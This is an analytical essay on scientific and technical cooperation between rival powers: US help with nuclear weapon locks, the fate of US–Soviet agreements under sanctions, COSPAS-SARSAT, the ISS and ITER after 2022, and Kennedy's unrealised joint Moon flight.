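Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why the United States has helped some nuclear rivals with safety and security but not others. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), he argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech without giving away how the weapon works. A complex one depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. To pass it on, specialists from both countries have to spend time on the details, which brings them close to weapon secrets. Ding expects this to happen only where the specialists already trust each other enough to work out what they can safely discuss.

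His cases fit this pattern:

| Country | Type of technology | Ties between specialists | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Weak | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks | New and fragile | The United States refused |
| Pakistan, around 2001 | Complex locks | Weak | The United States gave other security aid |
| Russia, from the mid-1990s | Complex security systems | Strong | The two countries worked together extensively |

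China asked the United States for information on locks in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it might have revealed too much about American weapon designs. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, for much of this period. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer that was "eager to learn" in nuclear science and safety. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s, but allegations of Chinese spying ended the collaboration a few years later.

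The two countries later turned to a less sensitive subject, the security of nuclear materials, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has derailed official contacts even on this subject, though experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

The United States and Pakistan were suspicious of each other. American lawyers saw legal obstacles to helping with the weapons themselves, and Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their weapons. Between 2001 and 2007, the United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistan. Pakistan reportedly developed its own locks.

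Russia received much more help. American and Soviet scientists had jointly measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and the heads of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. A 1994 agreement then allowed the two countries to share unclassified technical information about the safety and security of warheads. The scientists already had contacts to rely on when they began this more sensitive work.

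In the early 1970s American scientists gave their French colleagues more than the idea of a lock but less than a design. The French described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This was called "negative guidance", though each "no" still revealed some information. France was an ally, and an American government would have found such help much harder to defend if the scientists had been Soviet.

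Ding's argument is plausible, but a few cases are not enough to separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences between them. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and no longer much of a rival, which may explain its cooperation just as well as the scientists' friendships do. The Soviet case shows only that sharing a simple idea was politically possible. If the Soviets would have built locks anyway, we can learn little from it about whether sharing works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) nevertheless uses the locks as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer.

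### The case against helping

Safer weapons may be easier to deploy. A government that does not trust its soldiers with nuclear weapons has to keep the warheads in secure storage, which also makes a surprise attack harder. Good locks let the government give soldiers the weapons. Suppose a lock cuts the chance that troops misuse any one weapon by 90 percent. If the government then gives them ten times as many weapons, the overall risk of misuse is the same as before, and its rival faces a larger force that is ready to fire.

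History gives this objection some support. Locks made it easier for the United States to spread its weapons across Europe without losing control of them, and Soviet locks arrived at about the time that Soviet missiles began to carry their warheads permanently. But the Soviets wanted missiles that could fire quickly after surviving an attack, and would probably have deployed them with or without American advice. The objection is stronger against helping a country that still keeps its weapons in storage mainly because it cannot control them any other way.

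Helping a rival with safety locks can also expose weaknesses on both sides. A weapon that needs a code from headquarters is useless if the code never arrives, so an enemy who knows about the lock has an extra reason to attack headquarters or cut its communications. A detailed design could show how to bypass the lock. The country receiving help may have to reveal where its own safeguards are poor. Sharing only the general idea avoids most of these problems but helps the other side much less.

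A lock protects a weapon only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977, because commanders worried that the real codes might not reach them in a war. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the United States undermined its own safeguard for years, and the Soviet government could not have detected this even if it had known exactly how the locks worked.

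## What happened when relations broke down

Two political crises tested how well the joint projects could withstand conflict between the governments. The first began with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and worsened when Poland's government imposed martial law two years later. The second was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

### Sanctions in the early 1980s

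After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration kept all eleven science agreements in force but cut most of the work under them. It put off every high-level meeting and new project, and officials decided case by case which visits could go ahead. According to reports in the Reagan Library, the policy was to allow only activities with "low visibility" and substantial benefit to the United States. In the first half of 1980, exchanges fell to a quarter of their level a year earlier. But only one of more than 230 active projects had formally ended, so the two countries could in principle resume the rest.

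The Reagan administration went further. Its response to martial law in Poland included letting the space, energy, and science and technology agreements expire between May and July 1982. After the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, it also ended talks on renewing the transport agreement. State Department figures show how unevenly the cuts fell:

| Agreement | Short visits in both directions, January–June 1980 | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | What became of the agreement |
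| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy | 2 | 75 percent | Renewed in 1983 |
| Health and artificial hearts (two agreements) | 49 | 54 percent | Extended to 1987 |
| Transport | 0 | 50 percent | Renewal talks ended in 1983 |
| Environment | 51 | 45 percent | Extended to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 0 | 21 percent | Kept, but largely inactive |
| Science and technology | 21 | 11 percent | Lapsed in July 1982 |
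| Oceans | 30 | 5 percent | Renewed in December 1981 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | Lapsed in June 1982 |
| Space | 21 | – | Lapsed in May 1982 |
| Housing | 9 | – | Renewed |

An agreement could survive on paper with almost nothing happening under it, as the figures for the oceans show. The State Department admitted in a paper that officials had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". Old projects were finishing, and nobody had authority to start new ones. The Soviets also contributed to the decline. When Washington cancelled a high-level meeting on agriculture, they refused all other exchanges in that field and stopped sending farm statistics.

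The figure for atomic energy understates the disruption to fusion research because it also includes particle physics. American and Soviet fusion scientists made no exchange visits in fiscal year 1981. In 1982 they made about six trips in each direction, which the Department of Energy found especially useful, partly because so much new information had built up during the gap. Exchanges in particle physics were steadier. Soviet physicists spent about 260 person-weeks in American laboratories in 1981 and nearly as many in 1982, and supplied equipment including a detector worth about $4 million.

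Health remained the most active programme because officials regarded it as humanitarian. According to National Institutes of Health figures, the time spent on health visits grew by about a quarter, from about 13,700 person-hours in fiscal year 1981 to 17,300 in 1982, the year of the Polish sanctions. Some of the research needed few visits. In a study of 1,648 patients with advanced heart disease, about a third of them Soviet, doctors sent follow-up data to a computer centre in Seattle twice a year. The two countries also exchanged influenza strains. But they held no mental health exchanges in either year, and the Americans considered the subject politically sensitive because the Soviets were reportedly treating dissidents as mental patients.

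American scientists imposed some sanctions of their own. After the Soviet government sent Andrei Sakharov into internal exile in January 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended large meetings with Soviet physicists. Dickson (1980) reported that the academy's council saw "no long term national benefit" in adjusting exchanges to every political event, but acted after repeated requests from its members. The Soviets responded by halting all physics work under the science and technology agreement.

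The most expensive joint project to suffer was research on magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. The Soviets had spent about $20 million on a test facility for the programme, and the Americans had supplied a $4 million superconducting magnet, which the researchers used only seven times. In 1980 the US government held back another large component, worth about $10 million, which could be tested only at a Soviet pilot plant, and the component ended up in storage.

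### Space after the agreement lapsed

The most ambitious space project stalled well before the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study a joint flight of the American Space Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut station, possibly in 1981. The flight would have combined the Shuttle's ability to carry heavy loads with Salyut's ability to stay in orbit for much longer. But relations worsened over human rights, and the Americans postponed the meetings planned for 1978. Whelan, in *Soviet Space Cooperation*, reports that NASA's head, Robert Frosch, told senators in February 1980 that the talks had been on hold for more than a year and a half.

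Smaller exchanges continued until the space agreement lapsed. In 1981 American specialists spent 88 days in the Soviet Union under the agreement, and Soviet specialists spent 406 days in the United States, mostly because two large meetings took place there. In the first five months of 1982, American specialists spent 55 days in the Soviet Union, and Soviet specialists spent none in the United States.

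The lapse was a visible sign of Washington's disapproval, but it did the Soviet programme little harm and probably hurt NASA more. Two Soviet probes had landed on Venus that March, while the United States had no plans to send another spacecraft there before 1988. NASA was also receiving scans of cosmonauts' spines after long flights, which its own short Shuttle missions could not provide. A later State Department paper listed space among the few agreements that had clearly benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union.

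NASA kept some of the work going. The Soviets had carried American biology experiments on their satellites since 1975, free of charge. Whelan's *Soviet Space Cooperation In Biosatellite Programs* notes that on the first of these flights, the American experiments were self-contained packages and no Americans attended the launch or landing. In December 1983, a Soviet satellite carrying monkeys also carried American instruments, under older arrangements between NASA and a Soviet institute.

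Three other American instruments flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet. According to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of a report to Congress, one travelled as part of a West German package and the other two went through Hungary, and Moscow did not officially recognise the American role. These routes were useful for finishing existing work but were a poor substitute for an agreement. By 1984 Soviet officials were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not continue without an agreement.

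### The COSPAS-SARSAT rescue system

In June 1982, a month after the space agreement lapsed, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite for COSPAS-SARSAT, an international system for finding ships and aircraft in distress. Agencies from the United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union had agreed on the system in 1979. In 1980, Frosch had assured the senators that the new political restrictions would not affect search and rescue.

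The original system worked like this:

1. A ship or aircraft in trouble switched on a radio beacon, or a crash set it off.
2. A satellite passing overhead picked up the signal. The Doppler effect made its frequency seem to fall as the satellite went by. The timing of the change showed when the satellite had been closest, and its sharpness showed how far the beacon was from the satellite's path.
3. A ground station used these measurements to calculate the position, to within about 20 km for older beacons and 2.5 km for newer ones.
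4. A national control centre passed the position to the nearest rescue service.

COSPAS was the Soviet half of the system and SARSAT the Western half. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) found that the partners agreed on radio frequencies and coordinated their satellites' orbits, but exchanged no technology. Their control centres sent each other messages, and officials met occasionally to plan. The partners had to share only an interface, as with the Apollo–Soyuz docking ring.

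The first American satellite joined the Cospas-Sarsat search-and-rescue system in March 1983 and failed in June 1984. Until a replacement arrived that December, Western rescuers depended entirely on Soviet satellites, while the two governments had no space agreement.

By October 1984 COSPAS-SARSAT had helped to rescue 312 people. None were from the Soviet bloc, because Soviet ships and aircraft did not yet routinely carry beacons, whereas more than 200,000 American civilian aircraft did. Both sides ran the service, but in its early years only one really used it. The Soviets wanted a system for their merchant fleet and may have valued the prestige in the meantime. Washington had a simpler reason to stay, since leaving would have put American lives at risk.

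### The recovery

Reagan called for renewed space cooperation in June 1984, and Congress passed a resolution urging it that October. Soviet officials held back, partly because of Reagan's plan for a missile defence system in space. Relations improved after Gorbachev took power. At the Geneva summit of November 1985, the two leaders signed a new general exchange agreement. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (Phillips, 1986) described it as a revival of the agreement that had expired after the invasion of Afghanistan.

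In April 1987, after almost five years without a space agreement, the two countries' foreign ministers signed a new one covering 16 projects, mostly in science. The 1972 health agreement had never lapsed, and the Institute of Medicine's *Agreement for Scientific Cooperation* (1988) with the Soviet medical academy still cited it. Keeping the dormant agreements therefore had some value, even though it had not stopped the work under them from declining.

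The joint flights planned in 1977 took place after the Soviet Union dissolved. Between 1995 and 1998 the Shuttle docked nine times with Mir, the station that succeeded the Salyuts, and seven Americans lived aboard. Russia needed the roughly $400 million that NASA paid, and the US government hoped the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. In 1997 Mir had a serious fire and later a collision with a cargo craft. An American was on board both times, but NASA kept sending astronauts.

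By then Russia had also joined the American project that became the International Space Station. The station's first module, which Russia built with American money, went into orbit in November 1998, and people have lived there continuously since November 2000.

### The space station and ITER since 2022

The partners had built the station so that neither the Russian nor the American half worked well alone. Russian engines and fuel kept it from sinking into the atmosphere, while American solar panels supplied much of the power and American gyroscopes usually kept it pointing the right way. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. At the time, Russia's Soyuz was the only craft that could take Americans there.

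American companies had ended that dependence by 2022, but the station still needed both its Russian and American segments. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine that year, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. The crews and control centres carried on much as before.

In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment, with Americans flying on Soyuz and Russians on American craft. This meant that at least one American and one Russian would still be aboard the station to look after their own systems if one country's craft had to stop flying or a crew had to leave early. Frank Rubio flew on a Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina on a SpaceX capsule in October. The swaps have continued. Christopher Williams launched on a Soyuz in November 2025, and Andrei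 Fedyaev on a SpaceX capsule in February 2026. But in 2023 Russia agreed to stay in the station partnership only until 2028, two years short of its partners' commitment.

Each member of ITER, the project building a fusion reactor in France, makes parts and ships them to the site. In November 2022, nine months after invading Ukraine, Russia shipped a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across from St Petersburg. It arrived the following February, and Russia has sent other equipment since. Replacing Russia would have meant finding new makers for parts that had taken years to design and build. Russia also had little reason to leave, because a member that withdraws from the ITER agreement still owes its share of the construction costs.

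COSPAS-SARSAT has also kept its Russian members. Interfax's *Russia's Meteor-M satellites to be engaged in Cospas-Sarsat int'l search and rescue* (2025) reported that two more Russian satellites were ready to join. Sindou's *Status of the Cospas-Sarsat Programme* (2025) reported that the system had 45 participating countries and organisations and had helped 3,211 people in 2024. It no longer depends on one or two countries' satellites, as it did in 1984. ICAO's *Status of the Cospas-Sarsat Programme* listed more than 60 satellites in operation in 2026.

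Other projects ended. In 2022 the European Space Agency dropped Russia from ExoMars, a Mars rover mission, months before its planned launch on a Russian rocket. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its cooperation agreements with Russia expire in November 2024. Russia left a 2008 agreement on emergency response in the far north of Europe, according to ArcticToday's *Russia withdraws from Euro-Arctic rescue cooperation*.

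### Why some projects survived

Dependence on each other's hardware did most to keep cooperation going when a split would have done immediate damage. The magnetohydrodynamics programme and ExoMars both relied on expensive equipment from each side, but the partners lost only time and money when they ended. Suddenly ending cooperation on the space station could have endangered the crew and led to the loss of the station.

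Low visibility helped in the early 1980s, when American officials deliberately chose projects that would attract little attention. But it cannot explain why the space station survived, because the station is probably the best-known joint project in the world.

Having many members seems to help cooperation survive, but it was not enough at CERN or in the Arctic. Russia was a full partner in ITER, the space station and COSPAS-SARSAT, with its own equipment in each. At CERN it was only an observer, so the members could let their agreements with Russia expire without rebuilding the laboratory.

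Providing a practical service did not always protect cooperation either. The northern emergency agreement and COSPAS-SARSAT were both meant to save lives, but the northern agreement involved rescue teams from Russia and its neighbours training together. COSPAS-SARSAT's satellites and control centres can exchange distress signals with very little contact between officials.

The timing of renewals also mattered. The space and environment agreements both dated from May 1972 and were due to expire in May 1982. The Reagan administration decided in November 1981 to extend the environment agreement. In December, after Poland imposed martial law, the administration announced sanctions that included not renewing the space agreement. Space was more prominent and raised more worries about technology, so that agreement might have lapsed anyway. But the expiry date made it easy for Washington to punish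 Moscow by simply letting the agreement lapse. A similar decision about COSPAS-SARSAT came in October 1984, when its four member countries signed a new agreement to keep it running until 1990.

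## What protected these projects from the rivalry

Historians and policy analysts have offered many explanations for these projects, most of which can be reduced to six conditions. The table compares each case, including the satellite rescue system COSPAS-SARSAT, against these conditions. The last column covers President Kennedy's 1963 proposal for a joint flight to the Moon, which never happened. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

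| Condition | Polio vaccine | Smallpox | Apollo–Soyuz | Magnetic fusion | COSPAS-SARSAT | Safety locks | Joint Moon flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changed hands had little military value or sat behind a narrow interface | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Each side had something the other lacked | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |
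| Each government gained savings or prestige | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| A neutral host could take the credit | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Specialists had room to work once leaders had agreed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Leaders never agreed |
| Both sides could see whether the work had succeeded | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Where the conditions fail

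The best-supported explanation is that what the two countries exchanged had little military value, even when the subject they were working on had a lot. Smallpox was a weapon as well as a disease, but the vaccine the Soviets donated was made from a different virus. Nuclear locks were part of the most secret equipment either country owned, but the Americans disclosed only the general idea of a lock. Magnetic and pellet fusion make the best comparison because they share some of the same science. Governments opened magnetic fusion research in 1958, but the United States kept much of its pellet research secret until 1993 because it overlapped with bomb design.

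Even a safe exchange does not make the partner safe, since Soviet work on the smallpox weapon carried on throughout the eradication campaign.

Complementary strengths explain the health projects well. Sabin, for example, needed a large trial, and the Soviet Union needed a vaccine. They explain Apollo–Soyuz less well, because NASA could have rescued its own crews more easily than a Soyuz could. The Americans shared the idea of locks on nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union gave almost nothing back, because a safer Soviet arsenal benefited them too.

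That also makes the locks the only case where neither government clearly gained money or prestige. If greater safety counts as a gain, the condition holds in every case, but then it means little more than that governments cooperate when they see a reason to.

Apollo–Soyuz is the main exception to the need for a neutral host. It required the closest technical work of these projects, yet American and Soviet engineers dealt with each other directly. Sabin also sent his polio vaccine strains straight to Leningrad and Moscow. WHO's help mattered more with smallpox, partly because the campaign had to operate in dozens of other countries. The lack of a host did hurt the polio partners, who quarrelled over credit for years.

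There is also little evidence on whether neutral meeting places help. CSIS and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, held a four-day meeting of American and Chinese agriculture experts in Italy in 2024, partly to see whether a neutral location helped. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* describes the results on this point as somewhat inconclusive, since a neutral country can be much closer to one side or require visas from only one of them.

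Apollo–Soyuz also had close political supervision. National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes an order in which President Nixon put space cooperation under diplomats as well as the technical agencies. Their superiors still left the design of the docking ring to the engineers, who most needed freedom there. In the polio work, by contrast, Chumakov had to seek high-level approval for a project that he and Sabin had already begun.

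Both sides could check the results of smallpox eradication and Apollo–Soyuz by counting cases and watching the two spacecraft dock. The polio vaccine's safety was harder to check, because the trials could not show how often the vaccine caused paralysis. Nobody in Washington could check whether the locks on Soviet nuclear weapons worked or whether Soviet officers used them properly.

### Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon flight

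All but one of the projects in the table went ahead, so the conditions they share might be just as common among projects that governments refused. The success of a joint Moon landing, for example, would have been easy to check, but the two countries never attempted one.

Kennedy first raised the idea privately when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev refused. In The World's *Khrushchev's son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019), his son Sergei said Khrushchev feared that if engineers from the two countries worked together, the Americans would learn how weak the Soviet Union was and might be tempted to strike first. American debates about exchanges, by contrast, were mostly about losing technology.

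The two countries agreed on three small projects in 1962, through Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They would exchange weather pictures from satellites, bounce radio signals off the American balloon satellite Echo II, and share measurements of the Earth's magnetic field.

On 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a joint expedition to the Moon. Soviet diplomats seemed delighted. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory".

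Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, was drafting the speech and wanted a dramatic proposal to Moscow. According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, he thought "what the hell" and added the offer of a joint flight, forgetting that Kennedy had already suggested it in Vienna. The historian John Logsdon sees the offer as the next step in Kennedy's search for better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, following the test ban treaty that August. Both accounts can be right, since Kennedy could have kept the offer to improve relations even if Schlesinger added it on a whim.

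Some people at the time suspected that Kennedy wanted a way out of an expensive race. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, discussed the programme's delays and budget troubles in *The proposal for a joint lunar expedition* (1964), though he thought better relations with Moscow were also a motive. The historian Giles Alston later pointed out that Kennedy had hardly considered Congress before making the offer. A president trying to solve a budget problem would probably have thought more carefully about how Congress would react.

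Congress reacted badly. Representative Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight, told his staff he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". Another subcommittee came within one vote of cutting Kennedy's $5.7 billion budget request for NASA to $4.2 billion. On 10 October the House voted 302 to 32 for a smaller cut, to $5.1 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963).

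Congress also barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint moon landing with any other country unless Congress consented. Johnson (1963), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, called the ban undesirable in principle but admitted it would have no practical effect, because there was no chance of such a flight within the year.

Kennedy had presented the Moon programme as a race, which made cooperation difficult. Before the speech, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him in a memorandum quoted by Ezell and Ezell that he could press for cooperation or keep using the Soviet effort "as a spur to our own". Kennedy tried to do both, and some members of Congress wondered why they should keep funding a race if the Soviet Union was to be a partner.

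### Did Khrushchev accept?

Khrushchev was noncommittal in public. On 26 October he said that the Soviet Union had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success. His son Sergei later said that Khrushchev changed his mind and decided in early November to accept Kennedy's offer, according to Sietzen's *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (1997). Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that father and son agreed that a joint flight would save a great deal of money and protect Soviet prestige.

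This is possible, but the claim depends heavily on Sergei's memory. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, told The Space Review that most of what we know about the Soviet response comes from Sergei. The Soviet rocket forces also strongly opposed the idea, and Khrushchev would have had to overrule them.

*International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) goes further, stating that Khrushchev accepted in principle and that the heads of the two space agencies signed an agreement to that effect. The American records do not support this. James Webb, the head of NASA, wrote to President Johnson on 30 April 1964 that there had been no Soviet response to the American offer at the United Nations. His letter is filed with *Memorandum for the President* (Bundy, 1964). The agreements Webb knew about covered weather, communications and magnetic data. Cross also quotes a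 State Department memorandum suggesting that Khrushchev thought he could answer a vague offer with vague approval, which seems closer to the truth.

### The study of January 1964

Kennedy's offer led to an unusually detailed official study of what rivals could safely do together. On 12 November 1963 he ordered Webb to develop specific proposals, including some for the Moon landing, and asked for an interim report by 15 December, according to the CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)* (1963). Kennedy was assassinated ten days after giving the order, and Webb finished the work for Johnson in consultation with the State and Defense Departments and the CIA.

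Webb (1964), in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, recommended building up trust in four steps:

1. The two countries would carry out their existing agreement, on which the Soviets had missed most of the deadlines.
2. They would exchange detailed results from past crewed flights.
3. They would exchange general descriptions of their lunar programmes.
4. They would exchange more precise plans and look for duplicated work or useful trades.

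The order of the steps favored the United States, which had already published much of what it would have to give in the second and third steps and could check some of the Soviet answers against its own sources. Webb thought serious security questions would arise only at the fourth step. But the same order made the plan unattractive to Moscow, which had published far less and would have had to reveal its plans before getting anything substantial in return. If Khrushchev feared exposing Soviet weakness, Webb's test of good faith would have looked to him like a request for intelligence. Webb expected the Soviets to refuse.

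He therefore also assessed about 15 specific projects, including these:

| Project | Webb's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Exchange data on radiation and tiny meteoroids | Little security risk, but the Soviets had recently refused to explain their instruments |
| Share findings about the Moon's surface and landing sites | Each side might want to keep them secret |
| Launch an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket | Too much technology would change hands, including guidance |
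| Take an American lander to the Moon with a Soviet spacecraft | Would make the United States too dependent on the Soviets |
| Train astronauts in each other's programmes | Attractive as a way to open up the Soviet programme, but perhaps politically premature |
| Agree on common docking equipment for rescues | Too sensitive to appeal to either side |

In many races, as with landing sites, rivals are least likely to share information when it is most valuable. A country that was far ahead would have little to learn from the other. If the two were level, a good map of the surface might decide who won, so each would have a reason to hide its own.

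Webb's most important rule was that the United States should not make its own programme depend on the Soviets. NASA had already placed nearly all the major contracts for Apollo. Webb warned that if NASA gave the Soviets responsibility for an essential part, they could hold up the American programme while secretly continuing their own. He preferred robotic projects that would help both countries prepare for a Moon landing and leave each free to go alone.

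Johnson endorsed the report in March 1964 and gave Moscow until May to show its intentions. By the end of April, the only real progress was Soviet participation in the Echo II tests. In July, the Soviet rocket designer Sergei Korolev persuaded Khrushchev to approve a Soviet Moon landing, which he said would cost about $4 billion. The Soviet government made the landing a national priority on 3 August.

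Six years later, in July 1970, Thomas Paine offered to let two Soviet engineers examine NASA's docking designs in Houston, although Webb had thought docking equipment too sensitive. Paine wrote that he foresaw no particular technical difficulty. The rockets were just as military as before, but the Americans had already won the race to the Moon, both countries had learned to dock spacecraft, and NASA was asking for much less than a joint Moon landing.

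We cannot tell which of these changes mattered most, but the comparison suggests that what officials considered too sensitive to share depended partly on how close the race was and how narrowly engineers could define the joint work.

### Rival explanations

CSIS explains the smallpox campaign by three factors: WHO brought the countries together, eradication served each superpower's interests, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. This explanation fits smallpox well. The United States, for example, was spending $15–20 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had. The explanation fits Apollo–Soyuz less well, because that project had no equivalent of WHO and much less independence from politics. Only national interest clearly applies to both projects.

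In *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry*, an essay for the same CSIS–Brookings project, Leffler puts more weight on what leaders thought their countries needed. He argues that American presidents from Truman to Reagan saw cooperation as another way to pursue the national interest, including against other rivals. Kennedy said the main purpose of the 1963 test ban was to halt or delay China's development of an atomic bomb. Nixon pursued arms control partly because he doubted that Congress would pay for an unlimited arms race.

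Leffler's account is persuasive on treaties, which leaders have to negotiate or at least approve. It explains less about the health projects, where mid-level officials and scientists did most of the work. Manela even argues that leaders' lack of interest helped the smallpox campaign. The explanation can also become circular if we judge what leaders thought was in their interest only by whether they cooperated. The Moon proposal is a useful test because we have separate evidence of what Kennedy wanted. He saw a benefit in cooperating, but that was not enough to win over Congress or get an answer from Moscow.

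On another view, the rivalry itself drove cooperation. CSIS calls the Cold War a major driver of smallpox eradication, since both countries were competing for influence in poorer countries. In 1957 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that by working through the UN, "we then get credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics". Prestige was also one of the main reasons for Apollo–Soyuz.

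Competition can supply a motive, but the two countries competed throughout the period, so competition alone cannot explain why they agreed to some projects and refused others. They may have been more willing to cooperate when both could win. The Soviet Union could take pride in its smallpox vaccine while the United States took pride in its field teams. But only one country could be first on the Moon, and by late 1963 many Americans thought it would be theirs.

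Cross argues, less cynically, that space was a natural place to cooperate because amateur rocket societies and scientists had promoted the idea since the 1920s that space exploration should be peaceful and benefit everyone. This ideal probably made joint projects easier to propose and defend. But it was as popular with scientists in 1963 as in 1970, so it does not explain why one proposal failed and the other succeeded.

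### How much a few cases can establish

Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, but the table has only seven cases, and many of its entries are "partly". With so few cases, several explanations will fit equally well. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to judge a condition more generously. The cases are not independent, because the same two governments took part in all of them and learned from earlier projects.

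Most of the literature studies successes, which makes it harder to tell what protected these projects. The historical case studies in the CSIS–Brookings project, for example, all covered cooperation that took place. But refusals were common. Webb's report lists Soviet rejections of American offers to track their crewed flights, to exchange tracking stations, and to agree on ways to avoid contaminating the Moon and Mars.

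McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, deliberately included failures. It covers three attempts to reduce nuclear risks:

| Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" plan for each country to photograph the other from the air | Moscow rejected it within two weeks |
| A pause in nuclear testing from 1958 | Lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
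| An understanding in 1964–66 on who could control NATO's nuclear weapons | Succeeded, and opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |

McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to begin and last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders are thinking about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. He also advises governments to make inspections thorough enough to catch cheating without letting them be used to collect intelligence. The Moon proposal fits most of this. Webb's plan would have told the Americans far more than it told the Soviets, and Kennedy made his offer in public, which McDonnell warns against. But McDonnell's conclusions rest on only three cases, all concerning nuclear weapons, where cheating matters more than in a vaccine trial.

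Limits on what the two countries exchanged seem to have been the closest thing to a necessary condition for cooperation while they were rivals. Every project that went ahead had such limits to some degree, and comparing magnetic fusion with pellet fusion, and the docking ring with the Moon flight, also supports their importance. But in the 1990s, when the two countries no longer treated each other as enemies, they worked together on warhead security and a space station, both of which required much more sensitive exchanges.

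Some benefit to each government also looks necessary, though that is true almost by definition. Complementary strengths, a neutral host, freedom for specialists and visible results all seem to have helped, but each was missing from at least one project that succeeded. How much they helped probably depended on the project. A neutral host was far more useful for smallpox eradication, which involved dozens of countries, than for Apollo–Soyuz, which involved two spacecraft.

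These conditions are also better at explaining why projects started than why they lasted. The space station survived the war in Ukraine mainly because neither side could safely run it alone. Webb's rules forbade that kind of dependence, which made sense in 1964, when a Soviet withdrawal could have stopped the United States from landing on the Moon. But without that dependence, either side can easily give up a project when relations get worse, as the United States did with the space agreement in 1982.

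### Did the projects improve wider relations?

Some officials hoped that cooperation would make the two countries less hostile. According to Cross, Bundy wrote to Webb in 1962 that progress in space might even have an "automatic dampening effect on the Berlin crisis". The two countries reached a space agreement that June, and the Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The agreement, on weather satellites and magnetic fields, was small, so the crisis does not prove that a larger project would also have failed to reduce hostility. But Soviet officials told NASA for years that major cooperation would have to wait for better political relations, including disarmament. Byrnes likewise found that academic exchanges followed politics more than they influenced it.

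Apollo–Soyuz, the largest and most popular of the joint projects, is the best test of whether they could improve relations. It did not even lead to another flight. In 1974, more than a year before the docking, Kissinger's deputy Brent Scowcroft told him that the Soviets were moving very slowly on a second mission and that NASA doubted the value of repeating the first. Détente collapsed four and a half years after the docking.

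The National Security Archive writes that space cooperation remained "seemingly untouched" by the hostility that followed. This was true of COSPAS-SARSAT, but not of the space agreement or the planned Shuttle flight to a Salyut station.

Leffler makes the strongest case that cooperation changed the Cold War. He argues that détente weakened the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which borrowed heavily from Western banks and could not repay the loans when conditions worsened in the 1980s. Dissidents also used the human rights promises those governments had made in the Helsinki agreement of 1975. He adds that cooperation between 1965 and 1975 gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam and its troubles at home. If Leffler is right, détente had a large effect through loans, trade and human rights, but joint projects such as smallpox eradication and Apollo–Soyuz play almost no part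 in his argument.

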